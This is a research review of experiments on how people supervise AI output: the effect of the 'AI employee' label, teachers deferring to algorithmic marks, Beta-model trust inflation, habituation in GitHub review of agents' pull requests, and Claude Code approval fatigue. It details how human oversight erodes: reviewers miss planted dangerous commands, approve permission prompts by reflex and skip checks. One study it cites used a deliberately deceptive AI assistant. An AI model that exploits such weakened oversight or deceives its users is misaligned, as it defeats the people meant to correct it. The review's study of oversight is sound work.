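Managers thought that knowing the source had affected how they reviewed the documents. The tool group rated this effect at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly higher than the other groups did, but was no more accurate. The label also changed how much authority managers would give the author. About 43% of the tool group would have given an assistant like theirs at least some authority to decide things without a human. The figure was 23 percentage points higher in the human employee group. It was only 6 points higher in the AI employee group, a difference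 that could easily be chance. Managers seem to have distinguished firmly between people and machines when granting authority, but to have read the documents in much the same way whatever the label.

### What happened in firms with AI on the chart

Wiles and colleagues then split the managers by their answer to the earlier survey question about charts. The first column below gives the averages for the tool group. The other columns add the estimated effect of each label to those averages, so their values are approximate.

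| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms without AI agents on a chart** | | | |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Asked for another review, with a stake | 45% | 42% | 48% |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| **Firms with AI agents on a chart** | | | |
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 37% | 30% | 42% |
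| Asked for another review, with a stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |

In firms that don't list AI agents on their org chart, the label made very little difference to accuracy. In firms that do, calling the AI an employee cut the F1 score by about 7 points compared with calling it a tool. Managers caught about 30 of every 100 errors with the employee label and 37 with the tool label. Missing seven more errors would matter in a budget, but managers still missed about 63 of every 100 with the tool label.

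The rise in requests for another review is harder to interpret. Nearly everybody asked when nothing was at stake, so the researchers made each request a bet that the manager had caught fewer than half the errors. A manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half and lost three if she had caught more. If she didn't ask, she kept the tickets she had.

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the people making the extra requests were "passing the buck". But most managers caught well under half the errors, so many of them were right to ask. Wiles and colleagues also recorded whether each manager's request matched how well the manager had actually done. In firms with agents on a chart, the AI employee label improved this match by about 17 points. These managers reviewed less well but were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. If they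 had just believed that ALEX-3 made few mistakes, they should have asked for help less often.

### Who is responsible for Kevin?

Wiles's explanation is that calling an AI an employee makes managers feel less responsible for its mistakes. She told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that managers see mistakes by human subordinates and by tools as their own, but not mistakes by an AI employee. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares this to calling a spreadsheet Steve, which might lead people to believe that Steve made the mistake. One manager the team interviewed has an AI agent called Kevin at work. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

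To measure this, the researchers had managers divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. In firms with AI on the chart, labelling the AI an employee lowered the manager's share by about 9 points and raised the AI's by about 8. Managers in those firms took the most responsibility and caught the most errors with the human employee, and took the least and caught the fewest with the AI employee.

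However, the managers divided up the points after reviewing, so some who knew they had done badly may have been trying to shift the blame. In the other firms, managers took about 6 points less responsibility for the human employee's documents than for the tool's, but their accuracy hardly changed, so taking less responsibility doesn't always go with worse reviewing. An experiment could test Wiles's explanation directly by telling half the managers beforehand that they will answer for ALEX-3's mistakes.

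### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

Managers were randomly assigned a label, so comparing the labels within firms that list AI on the org chart is fair, though the sample there is small. But the firms themselves chose whether to list AI. Managers at firms that did were more likely to work for a company with more than 10,000 employees (31% against 17% elsewhere), to hold the lowest of the three ranks surveyed (43% against 30%), and to have a boss who encouraged them to use AI (71% against 53%). Any of these differences could explain why the label mattered at those firms, so the experiment doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart makes managers careless.

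Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis with managers divided by daily AI use, by whether they worked in technology and by firm size, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern. The chart is therefore less likely to be merely a sign of a large or enthusiastic company. They did not report the same test for rank or for encouragement from the boss.

The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, as in the full survey, the subgroup has about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed between the two kinds of firm by 8.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16, so the true difference could be large or barely noticeable.

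It is also unclear whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. People who try enough ways of dividing a sample will eventually find one where the treatment seems to work. Registering plans in advance can guard against this, and the team did so. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates from 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. (The March draft puts the fieldwork in January 2025, which must be a slip, since the university's ethics board approved the study in December 2025.) The entry lists the three labels, the outcomes and the variables used to balance the groups, but does not mention organisational charts. A fuller analysis plan exists but is not public in the registry, so readers can't check there whether it included the subgroup.

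If the subgroup wasn't planned, the accuracy result is weak. A difference that large between the two kinds of firm would occur by luck alone about 3% of the time. But the draft reports four ways of dividing the managers, and a simple correction for this raises the figure to about 12%, above the usual 5% limit. The figure for requests stays under 2% after the same correction. The evidence is therefore stronger that the label made these managers ask for more help than that it made them catch fewer errors.

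The result is more credible because the managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. The researchers also had a reason to expect the pattern, since "AI employee" may sound like an empty phrase to people who have never worked with one.

### More than one thing changed

The introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently" started using their tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might be more cautious with a new tool, and six months without a reported serious problem might make ALEX-3 seem reliable. The tool group also read that they had produced the drafts themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had written its own. If managers in the tool group catch more errors, this may be because they were told the drafts were theirs rather than because the AI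 was called a tool.

These differences can't explain the subgroup result alone. Managers in other firms read the same introductions and didn't react to them. Alex, the human employee, had also been on the team for six months and written the drafts, yet managers in firms with AI on the chart showed no drop in accuracy with him. But the details could still matter in combination. A manager who already works with an AI agent may know what six months of good work from one looks like, and may read "six months" as a track record when others don't. To separate the effect of time on the job from that of the "employee" label, a researcher would need versions with a new AI employee and with a tool the manager has used for six months.

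For now, the experiment compares a new tool that the manager used to write a draft with an established AI subordinate that wrote the draft itself. This comparison is useful to employers because real firms that call an agent an employee usually change several of these things at once. It is less useful for measuring the effect of the label alone.

### Where 16% and 18% come from

Many articles about the experiment say that managers caught 16% or 18% fewer errors when an AI employee had written the documents. The 16% figure is actually the fall in the F1 score in firms with AI on the organization chart, a drop of 0.069 from 0.44. That score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real. The share of errors caught fell by about 7 points from 37%, which is a 19% fall.

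The 18% figure appeared in May 2026, when members of the team wrote about the experiment in Harvard Business Review. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises that article as finding that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". This is close to the 19% for recall, so it may be the same measure from a slightly different analysis, but this isn't clear from the summary. The 16% figure appeared both before and after the article, so the researchers did not replace one number with the other. It is in the abstract for an April talk, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), and in HCAMag's account of a July version of the paper with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*.

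The bigger problem is that some accounts don't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. BCG's summary presents the 18% as a result for a study of more than 1,200 managers, but the experiment had 813, and the effect appeared in perhaps a quarter of them. In their own summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanising AI can "reduce review quality" without mentioning that the average effect was zero. Rogelberg also describes the effect as if it held for everyone. She adds that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs, but in the March draft the label had no effect on that worry. The link came from the earlier survey, where managers whose leaders called AI a teammate tended to be more worried. The Star, HCAMag and Krass all explain that most managers were unaffected, though The Star does so well after an opening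 that suggests otherwise.

In a firm without AI on its org chart, the best estimate from this experiment is that renaming every agent a "tool" would not change how many errors reviewers catch. An executive who read only the shorter summaries might expect reviewers to catch about a fifth more.

### Experts who correct a machine's marks

In a larger experiment, the label changed experts' behaviour, but only for one kind of mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithmic grading system had.

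The mark was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were right, so they only had to notice that the mark didn't fit the list and enter a better one. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

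When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The regression estimate is 0.30 points, which gives the 22% in the abstract. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. As with the managers, the label had a smaller effect than the general tendency to correct too little. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and even teachers who thought it came from a colleague corrected only about half of that on average.

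This is better evidence for the tool explanation than the managers' experiment, because these experts did defer more to a machine than to a colleague. But if people generally left machines unchecked, the experts should have deferred more to the machine's lenient marks too. People may expect a machine to be strict, and so see a severe mark from one as rigour and a generous mark as a malfunction. That belief about how machines make mistakes would be narrower than the perfect automation schema described in the previous section.

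Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the source of the mark on qualities including ability, intentions and responsibility. Teachers rated the algorithm well below the colleague in both versions, yet followed it more in the harsh version. Like Skitka's students with their flight instruments, they relied on it more than their stated opinions would suggest. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attribute over half of the harsh-mark effect to perceived ability and responsibility. But the analysis is based on correlations between the ratings and the marks, and the teachers gave their ratings after marking the work, so it can't establish which caused which.

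The teachers who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. Managers at firms with AI on the organization chart are also more familiar with AI than most. But Wiles and colleagues found that the label affected managers who used AI every day about as much as those who didn't. Familiarity with AI in general may matter less than what people have learned to expect from it in a particular role.

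The two experiments also made different comparisons. Nobody told the teachers that the grading system was an employee, so their results can't show whether framing an AI as an actor helps or harms checking. The teachers marked a single exercise, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, so neither their pay nor a real student's grade depended on marking it correctly.

### Does it matter whether people believe the label?

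A survey of 751 US employees who used AI at least weekly, followed by two experiments with written scenarios, suggests that describing an AI as a teammate can have the opposite effect from seeing it as one. Employees who already saw AI as a teammate trusted it more and were more willing to accept it. In the experiments, describing an AI as a teammate led people to attribute more of a mind to it, which was associated with greater acceptance. But once the researchers controlled for this, the description itself was associated with lower acceptance on some measures. The word "teammate" may appeal to people who find it believable and irritate those who don't.

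That could help explain why the managers' average was so close to zero while those with AI on the chart reacted. However, acceptance in these studies meant things like finding the AI useful and intending to use it, and none of the studies counted missed errors.

Trust in an AI also varies with the kind of mind people attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities, then make a series of decisions that they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Participants who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of experience, such as having emotions, took it somewhat less often. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't change what anyone believed. But they suggest that the effect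 of calling an AI an "actor" may depend on what people take the word to imply. People may accept more of an "AI employee's" work if the label mainly suggests competence, and less if it mainly suggests an inner life.

### When the AI does something that can't be undone

ALEX-3 was called an employee, but it drafted documents just as the tool did, and a manager who missed an error did no damage to a real company. People might react more strongly to an AI that takes actions.

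*Assistant or Actor?* examined this question by having 20 students work through five tasks. Their trust in the AI fell most, and their demand to approve its actions rose most, when it sent an email that could not be recalled. This suggests that people become warier when a system's actions have consequences they can't reverse, whatever the system is called.

Twenty students are too few to show how large the effect is, or whether a finance director would react the same way. The email also combined two changes, because the agent acted instead of just writing, and its action was irreversible. People would also want to be asked before an ordinary mail-merge program sent a message to every customer, though they don't think of it as a colleague. To test whether being an actor matters in itself, a researcher could compare an agent that sends an email with one that saves a draft, and give the students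 a minute to undo either action.

A person who insists on approving every email may still approve them all without reading them. The students' reaction shows that they wanted control over the action, but not that they would have checked the emails carefully enough to notice a wrong figure.

### Which predictions survive?

The managers' experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the tool explanation. If people check an AI less because they see it as a tool, the managers who thought a human had written the documents should have caught more errors than those who thought a tool had, but they didn't. The machine heuristic and the expectation of near-perfection predicted the same difference. The results from the Greek teachers still give those two ideas some support, but only for harsh marks. Jones's view of trust suggested that people might check a colleague *less*, out of respect,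 but there was no sign of that in the managers' experiment either.

The accountability account predicted that managers would check a tool more closely than an AI employee. That was wrong for the average manager but held for managers whose firms list AI on the organization chart. The social-response account makes a similar prediction for an AI teammate, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. The accountability account fits the results slightly better, because managers both shifted responsibility to the AI and asked for more reviews. People who were merely being agreeable towards a teammate would have had no obvious reason to ask someone to check its work.

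Nguyen's account predicted little difference between labels for people who are new to an assistant, which is roughly what happened. It doesn't predict the effect in firms where AI employees are part of the routine, because Nguyen's kind of trust grows through practice with a particular thing, and all of the managers were meeting ALEX-3 for the first time. They had read that it had been on the team for six months, but they had no experience of its drafts turning out fine.

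None of these experiments tested the predictions about how people react to a visible error, because the managers and teachers worked through a single session and never learned what they had missed. In an office, the manager would see ALEX-3's next budget the following month, after the last one had either caused trouble or passed without comment.

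## How does trust grow with routine use, and does checking fall as it grows?

People who use an AI assistant every day learn how reliable it is from its results. If the last fifty drafts were fine, it is reasonable for them to trust the next one more, whether they see the assistant as a tool or a colleague. But people can learn only from the errors they notice, and they notice fewer when they check less. Their trust can therefore rise well above what the assistant's reliability justifies, even if they have never thought about which it is.

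### Trust as a running count

A simple model treats trust as a running count of successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust in a robot with a Beta distribution, which statisticians use for beliefs about an unknown success rate. It has two parameters, α and β. In effect, α counts successes and β counts failures, and the success rate the person expects is:

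Expected success rate = α ÷ (α + β)

Someone who has no idea how good an assistant is can start with α = 1 and β = 1. This uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the expected rate is 50%. Each good draft adds 1 to α and each bad one adds 1 to β. After nine good drafts and one bad one, the expected rate is 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%. As the count grows, each new draft changes the estimate less.

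Guo and Yang also let a failure add more to β than a success adds to α, because people often react more strongly to a machine's mistakes. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that they tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's predictions of trust were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that after 40 trials with an automated system, people's trust in it still depended on how inclined they had been to trust automation before they began, as well as on how reliable the system had been.

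### Errors that count as successes

Suppose the manager uses her assistant 200 times and it gets 5% of its outputs wrong, or ten in all. She checks every fifth output, and these 40 contain two of the errors on average. She spots half of the errors she checks for, so she sees one. Nothing looked wrong with the other 199 outputs, so she counts them all as successes.

Her α is now 200 and her β is 2, so she estimates an error rate of 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. The table compares this estimate with two better ways of counting, and with what happens after ten times as many uses.

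| What she counts | Successes | Failures | Estimated error rate after 200 uses | After 2,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output, with all errors known | 190 | 10 | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Only the outputs she checked | 39 | 1 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Every output, with unnoticed errors as successes | 199 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

More experience makes her estimate worse. In the long run it approaches the true error rate multiplied by the share of outputs she checks and the share of errors she spots in them, which is 5% × 20% × 50%, or 0.5%. The 4.8% in the second row is close to the truth partly by luck, because the prior adds an imaginary failure to a small count. If she left unchecked outputs out of the count, her estimate would settle at 2.5%, half the true rate, because she would still miss half of the errors in the work she checked.

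She may also find no errors in 200 uses, as about 37% of users in her position would. If she does find one, she would have to give it about ten times the weight of a success to estimate the error rate roughly correctly.

Her estimate then affects how much she checks. Suppose a check takes €15 worth of her time and spots half of the errors, and a missed error costs €1,000. At the true error rate, each check saves €25 on average, so it is worth doing. At the rate she believes in, it would save only €5, so from her point of view it makes sense to check less.

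If she cuts back to checking one output in ten, she will see about one error in the next 400 uses instead of two, and her trust will rise further. If the supplier then replaces the model with one that makes twice as many errors, she will see about one error in 200 uses, as she did at the start, and have no reason to think that anything has changed.

This doesn't depend on what she thinks the assistant is, because she would overestimate a human colleague in the same way if she sampled his work at the same rate. The model is therefore an alternative to the tool explanation, since it predicts that people will do little checking of anything that has seemed to work for a long time. Sociologists call it the normalisation of deviance when a whole organisation learns in this way that it can skip a safeguard.

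The example is too pessimistic for work where errors show up on their own. Faulty code often crashes, and a customer who receives a wrong invoice will usually complain. But the cancelled licence in the manager's budget may be noticed only if somebody compares the plan with actual spending a year later.

### Do people really learn this way?

People don't keep exact counts, and they seem to learn more slowly than they would under the model. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 US adults work with a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely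 the assistant was to be right next time.

To work out how far each estimate *should* move, the researchers needed to know how firmly people held their first opinion, so they asked participants in advance what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose a participant starts at 70% and expects to move to 73% after a right answer and to 63% after a wrong one. In the Beta model, her α and β then add up to 9, so she holds her opinion as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers.

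Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the model. If the manager did the same, her unearned trust would grow more slowly, but she would also react less when she finally caught a mistake.

Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. When participants finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. A manager who learns that her AI assistant writes good English may therefore trust its price forecasts too much at first.

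These participants saw the correct answer every time, even when they had handed the question over, and few office workers get feedback like that. The experiment is good evidence of how people learn from errors they see, but it doesn't measure how much trust they build up when errors go unnoticed.

### Faults in simulated plants

Researchers studied how faults affect trust long before AI assistants existed. Lee and Moray used a simulated juice plant to model how operators' trust changed over time after a fault. They explained the choice between manual and automatic control by comparing operators' trust in the controller with their confidence in running the plant themselves.

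In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two experiments with a similar plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and ran the plant by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which could let trust and neglect reinforce each other.

Muir and Moray also described trust as based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and later on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The order in which trust develops is therefore less certain than the link between trust and use.

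How well people notice a machine's failures can depend on whether its reliability varies, as well as on its average reliability. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures.

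Average reliability doesn't predict this result, because the switching routine's average lay between the two constant levels. People may keep checking a system that changes, but stop once it has behaved the same way for long enough, even if it isn't very reliable.

The decline also occurred only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A manager approving a budget is rarely in that position, since she usually has several other things to do.

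### Eleven thousand reviews of AI-written code

The best evidence from real work comes from programming, because programmers often leave a public record of their reviews. On the code-sharing site GitHub, people, and now AI agents, propose changes to a project by submitting "pull requests". A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment on it.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided the whole set into ten stages of experience:

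| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments per review fell by 22%. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers came to approve more often, but 28% came to approve less often.

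Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. One is that something changed for everyone during those months. They estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for 343 reviewers, and only experience clearly predicted approval. This result is useful but not fully reliable, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together. Another is that the agents submitted easier work over time, but the typical pull request did not get smaller.

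General leniency does not appear to explain why reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests, since it would also have raised approvals of humans' requests. In reviews of 6,618 pull requests by humans in the same projects, the approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June. Over the same period, the rate for agents' requests rose from 30.7% to about 10 points above the rate for humans'.

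Familiarity may explain why reviewers relaxed with AI agents but not with human programmers. They had worked with human programmers for years, while AI agents were new to many of them, so they may still have been learning how far to trust the agents. The difference is therefore not clear evidence for the tool explanation.

The study's main weakness is that it does not measure code quality. All four agents with enough data to analyse received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers *should* have approved more of it. Yu and colleagues found similar shifts across three agents among people who had reviewed code from several, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But there were too few such people to be sure, and the three agents could have improved at the same time.

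The median wait between a request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show whether checking fell either. The wait includes time the request spent in a queue, so a reviewer who took longer to respond may still have spent less time reading.

A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), analysed the language of 10,104 comments from the same reviews. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, vocabulary, technical detail and practical suggestions showed no steady decline. The average comment had 17.6 words at the first stage and 17.5 at the last. The researchers had expected comments to become vaguer or more repetitive before approvals rose, which would have given project leaders an early warning.

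The follow-up also tested which change came first. Shifts in approval predicted later shifts in how technical the comments were, with little sign of the reverse. An organisation that waits for comments to get worse would therefore probably notice the shift in approval too late. A more sensitive analysis found changes in individual reviewers' style, but these varied in direction from person to person, so they don't necessarily mean anyone was reading less carefully.

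### From approving each step to letting the agent run

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has data on how people supervise the agent while it works, whereas code review happens after it has finished. At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

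However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

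The interruptions are weak evidence that users supervise agents this way, though it would be sensible to do so. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. And people interrupt for many reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

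The most experienced users may also have trusted the agent more than most from their first week. They used it heavily. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a less favourable account of how people use permission prompts. It reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests, and suggests that many were clicking by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were still exercising some judgement.

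In a test that Anthropic commissioned, testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A planted test is more informative than an approval rate. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in both readings. In February it was arguing against rules that would make people approve every action, and in August it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI company Perplexity, like Anthropic, regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

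### Sensible adjustment or habit?

There are two main explanations for why experienced users approve more. They may have recalibrated, learning that the system is usually right and becoming less vigilant accordingly. Or they may have habituated, paying less attention to a request because they have seen so many like it without consequence.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over recalibration as the explanation, mainly because reviewers' comments fell. They argue that reviewers who had merely recalibrated would have approved more requests but inspected them as thoroughly as before. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

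This argument has two problems. Reviewers comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. Inspecting less can also be rational. If an agent's error rate really has fallen from 10% to 2%, checking its work as closely as before is probably a waste of time.

A third possibility, between the two, is that reviewers adjust their trust sensibly to the record they have, like the manager in the example. But that record leaves out the errors they missed, so their trust would still be too high.

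People's own accounts suggest that they check less sometimes by choice and sometimes through inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI. Some realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. A visible failure could make them pay attention again.

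That recovery can be partial. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds, with an AI assistant that was helpful in the first round and deceptive in the second. When the deception began, the share of participants who asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. So some people noticed, but the number who went straight to the AI without watching the relevant part increased over the three rounds.

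Better data could separate the explanations:

| Measurement | Well-calibrated reviewers | Habituated reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that surface after approval | No more per approved change than before | More as reviewers gain experience |
| Time spent reading | Falls for routine work, stays high for complex or risky work | Falls for everything |
| Planted errors in risky work | Reviewers keep catching them | Reviewers catch fewer over time |
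| A new version that makes more errors | Reviewers soon check more | Little change until something serious happens |

Yu, Liu and Zhang regard defects found after approval as the cleanest test, but their dataset doesn't include them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking review time alongside approval rates. If people spend less time on each review but approve the same share, or spend no longer on complex work than on simple work, their attention may be declining. Researchers would need to measure active reading time, because the time a review spends in the queue includes whatever else the reviewer was doing.

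Reviewers may check less out of habit, or because they have counted errors they didn't notice as successes. An employer could test which by showing them the system's true error rate. Reviewers who had miscounted should then check more. If a reviewer understands the figure and still clicks "approve" without reading, habit is the more likely cause.

### Does trust predict checking at all?

Operators in Muir and Moray's research monitored a machine less when they trusted it more, but this pattern may not hold for everyday chatbot use. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 37% agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it.

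The correlation between the trust and checking ratings was 0.01, where −1 would mean that checking always falls in step with rising trust. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which rules out a strong negative relationship but not a weak one. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, still too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

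The survey measured each attitude or habit with a single question, which tends to make real correlations look weaker. If each question had a reliability of 0.6, for example, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as −0.15. About 70% of the respondents were students, and most of the sample studied or worked in technical fields, so the results are weak evidence about a typical finance department.

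People may not check AI output as much as they think. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a study whose participants reported a strong habit of verifying it. When researchers watched them work, they often checked intermediate results early in a session but checked less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. Their trust rose over the same period, but tiredness and time pressure alone could explain the decline in checking.

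The survey also compares different people at one moment, while the worry about routine use is that the same person checks less over time. People who trust an assistant more may give it more important work, which deserves more checking. That could hide a tendency for each person to check the same kind of work less as they get used to the assistant. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and record what they open before accepting an output.

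Pyae's respondents also give little support to the idea that seeing a chatbot as a tool stops people from checking it. Most of those who described its role called it something like a tool or an assistant, and some added in the same answer that they have to recheck what it tells them. Some who called it a teammate also said they have to recheck its answers.

Trust seems to predict whether people hand over a task. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants were much more likely to let the assistant answer when they believed it would be right, and less likely when they felt confident in their own ability. But they had to decide before seeing its answer and couldn't verify it, so the experiment measured reliance and doesn't show how carefully they would have examined an answer they could check.

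People don't always need to trust an AI to rely on it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), participants rejected the idea that an AI could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They kept using chatbots despite errors because they valued how capable the chatbots made them feel. A model of reliance based only on the chatbots' successes and failures would wrongly predict that these participants would use them less after seeing mistakes.

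As people use AI more, they may also become less confident that they can check its answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about how they solve problems. For difficult problems, AI use rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the results fell from 86% to 68%. Some people may therefore accept even an answer they doubt, because they don't think they could find the mistake in it.

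## How many AI errors do people miss, and why do they skip the check?

In most experiments that measured how often people accept a machine's wrong outputs, they accepted more than half. Some people didn't check because it didn't seem worth the effort. Others checked in a way that could not have exposed the mistake.

### When is a check worth making?

A check takes time, so it is worth making only if it prevents a larger loss. On average, it pays when:

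Chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of the lines in the manager's budget are wrong, checking a line has a 50% chance of catching an error, and each missed error costs €500. Checking a line saves €5 on average (2% × 50% × €500), so it is just worth doing if it takes €4 worth of her time. But if she believes that only 1% of the lines are wrong, perhaps because she counted errors she didn't notice as successes, the check seems to save €2.50 and she skips it.

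The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.6%, so a small misjudgement of the rate is enough to reverse her decision. People can misjudge an AI's error rate by much more than that. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. At the failure rates they had seen, this chance was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, but the average bid fell only from $0.27 to $0.21. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool at this stage, so they may have expected a different success rate, but they still seem to have reacted weakly to a fivefold difference in errors.

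Even a cheap check can cost more than it saves. Reading the budget through might cost the manager only €1, but if it finds 5% of the errors, it saves just 50 cents. Opening the contracts list is worth more, though it also costs more. Someone who has only ever checked drafts by reading them through may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

The formula assumes that whoever does the check also bears the loss, which is often untrue at work. The manager spends her own afternoon on the check, but the department loses the €500. If she feels a tenth of that loss, perhaps through embarrassment or a worse appraisal, the check is worth 50 cents to her. She would have to bear at least 80% of the loss before spending €4 made sense for her, so she has a good reason to skip a check that her employer would want her to do.

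Checking can take more time than the AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own would take. Where this is true, doctors save time by using the drafts only if they don't correct them properly.

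### Pilots and a false fire warning

The effort and risk are very different in a cockpit, where a check may take seconds and a missed error can harm the pilot and everyone else on board. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors.

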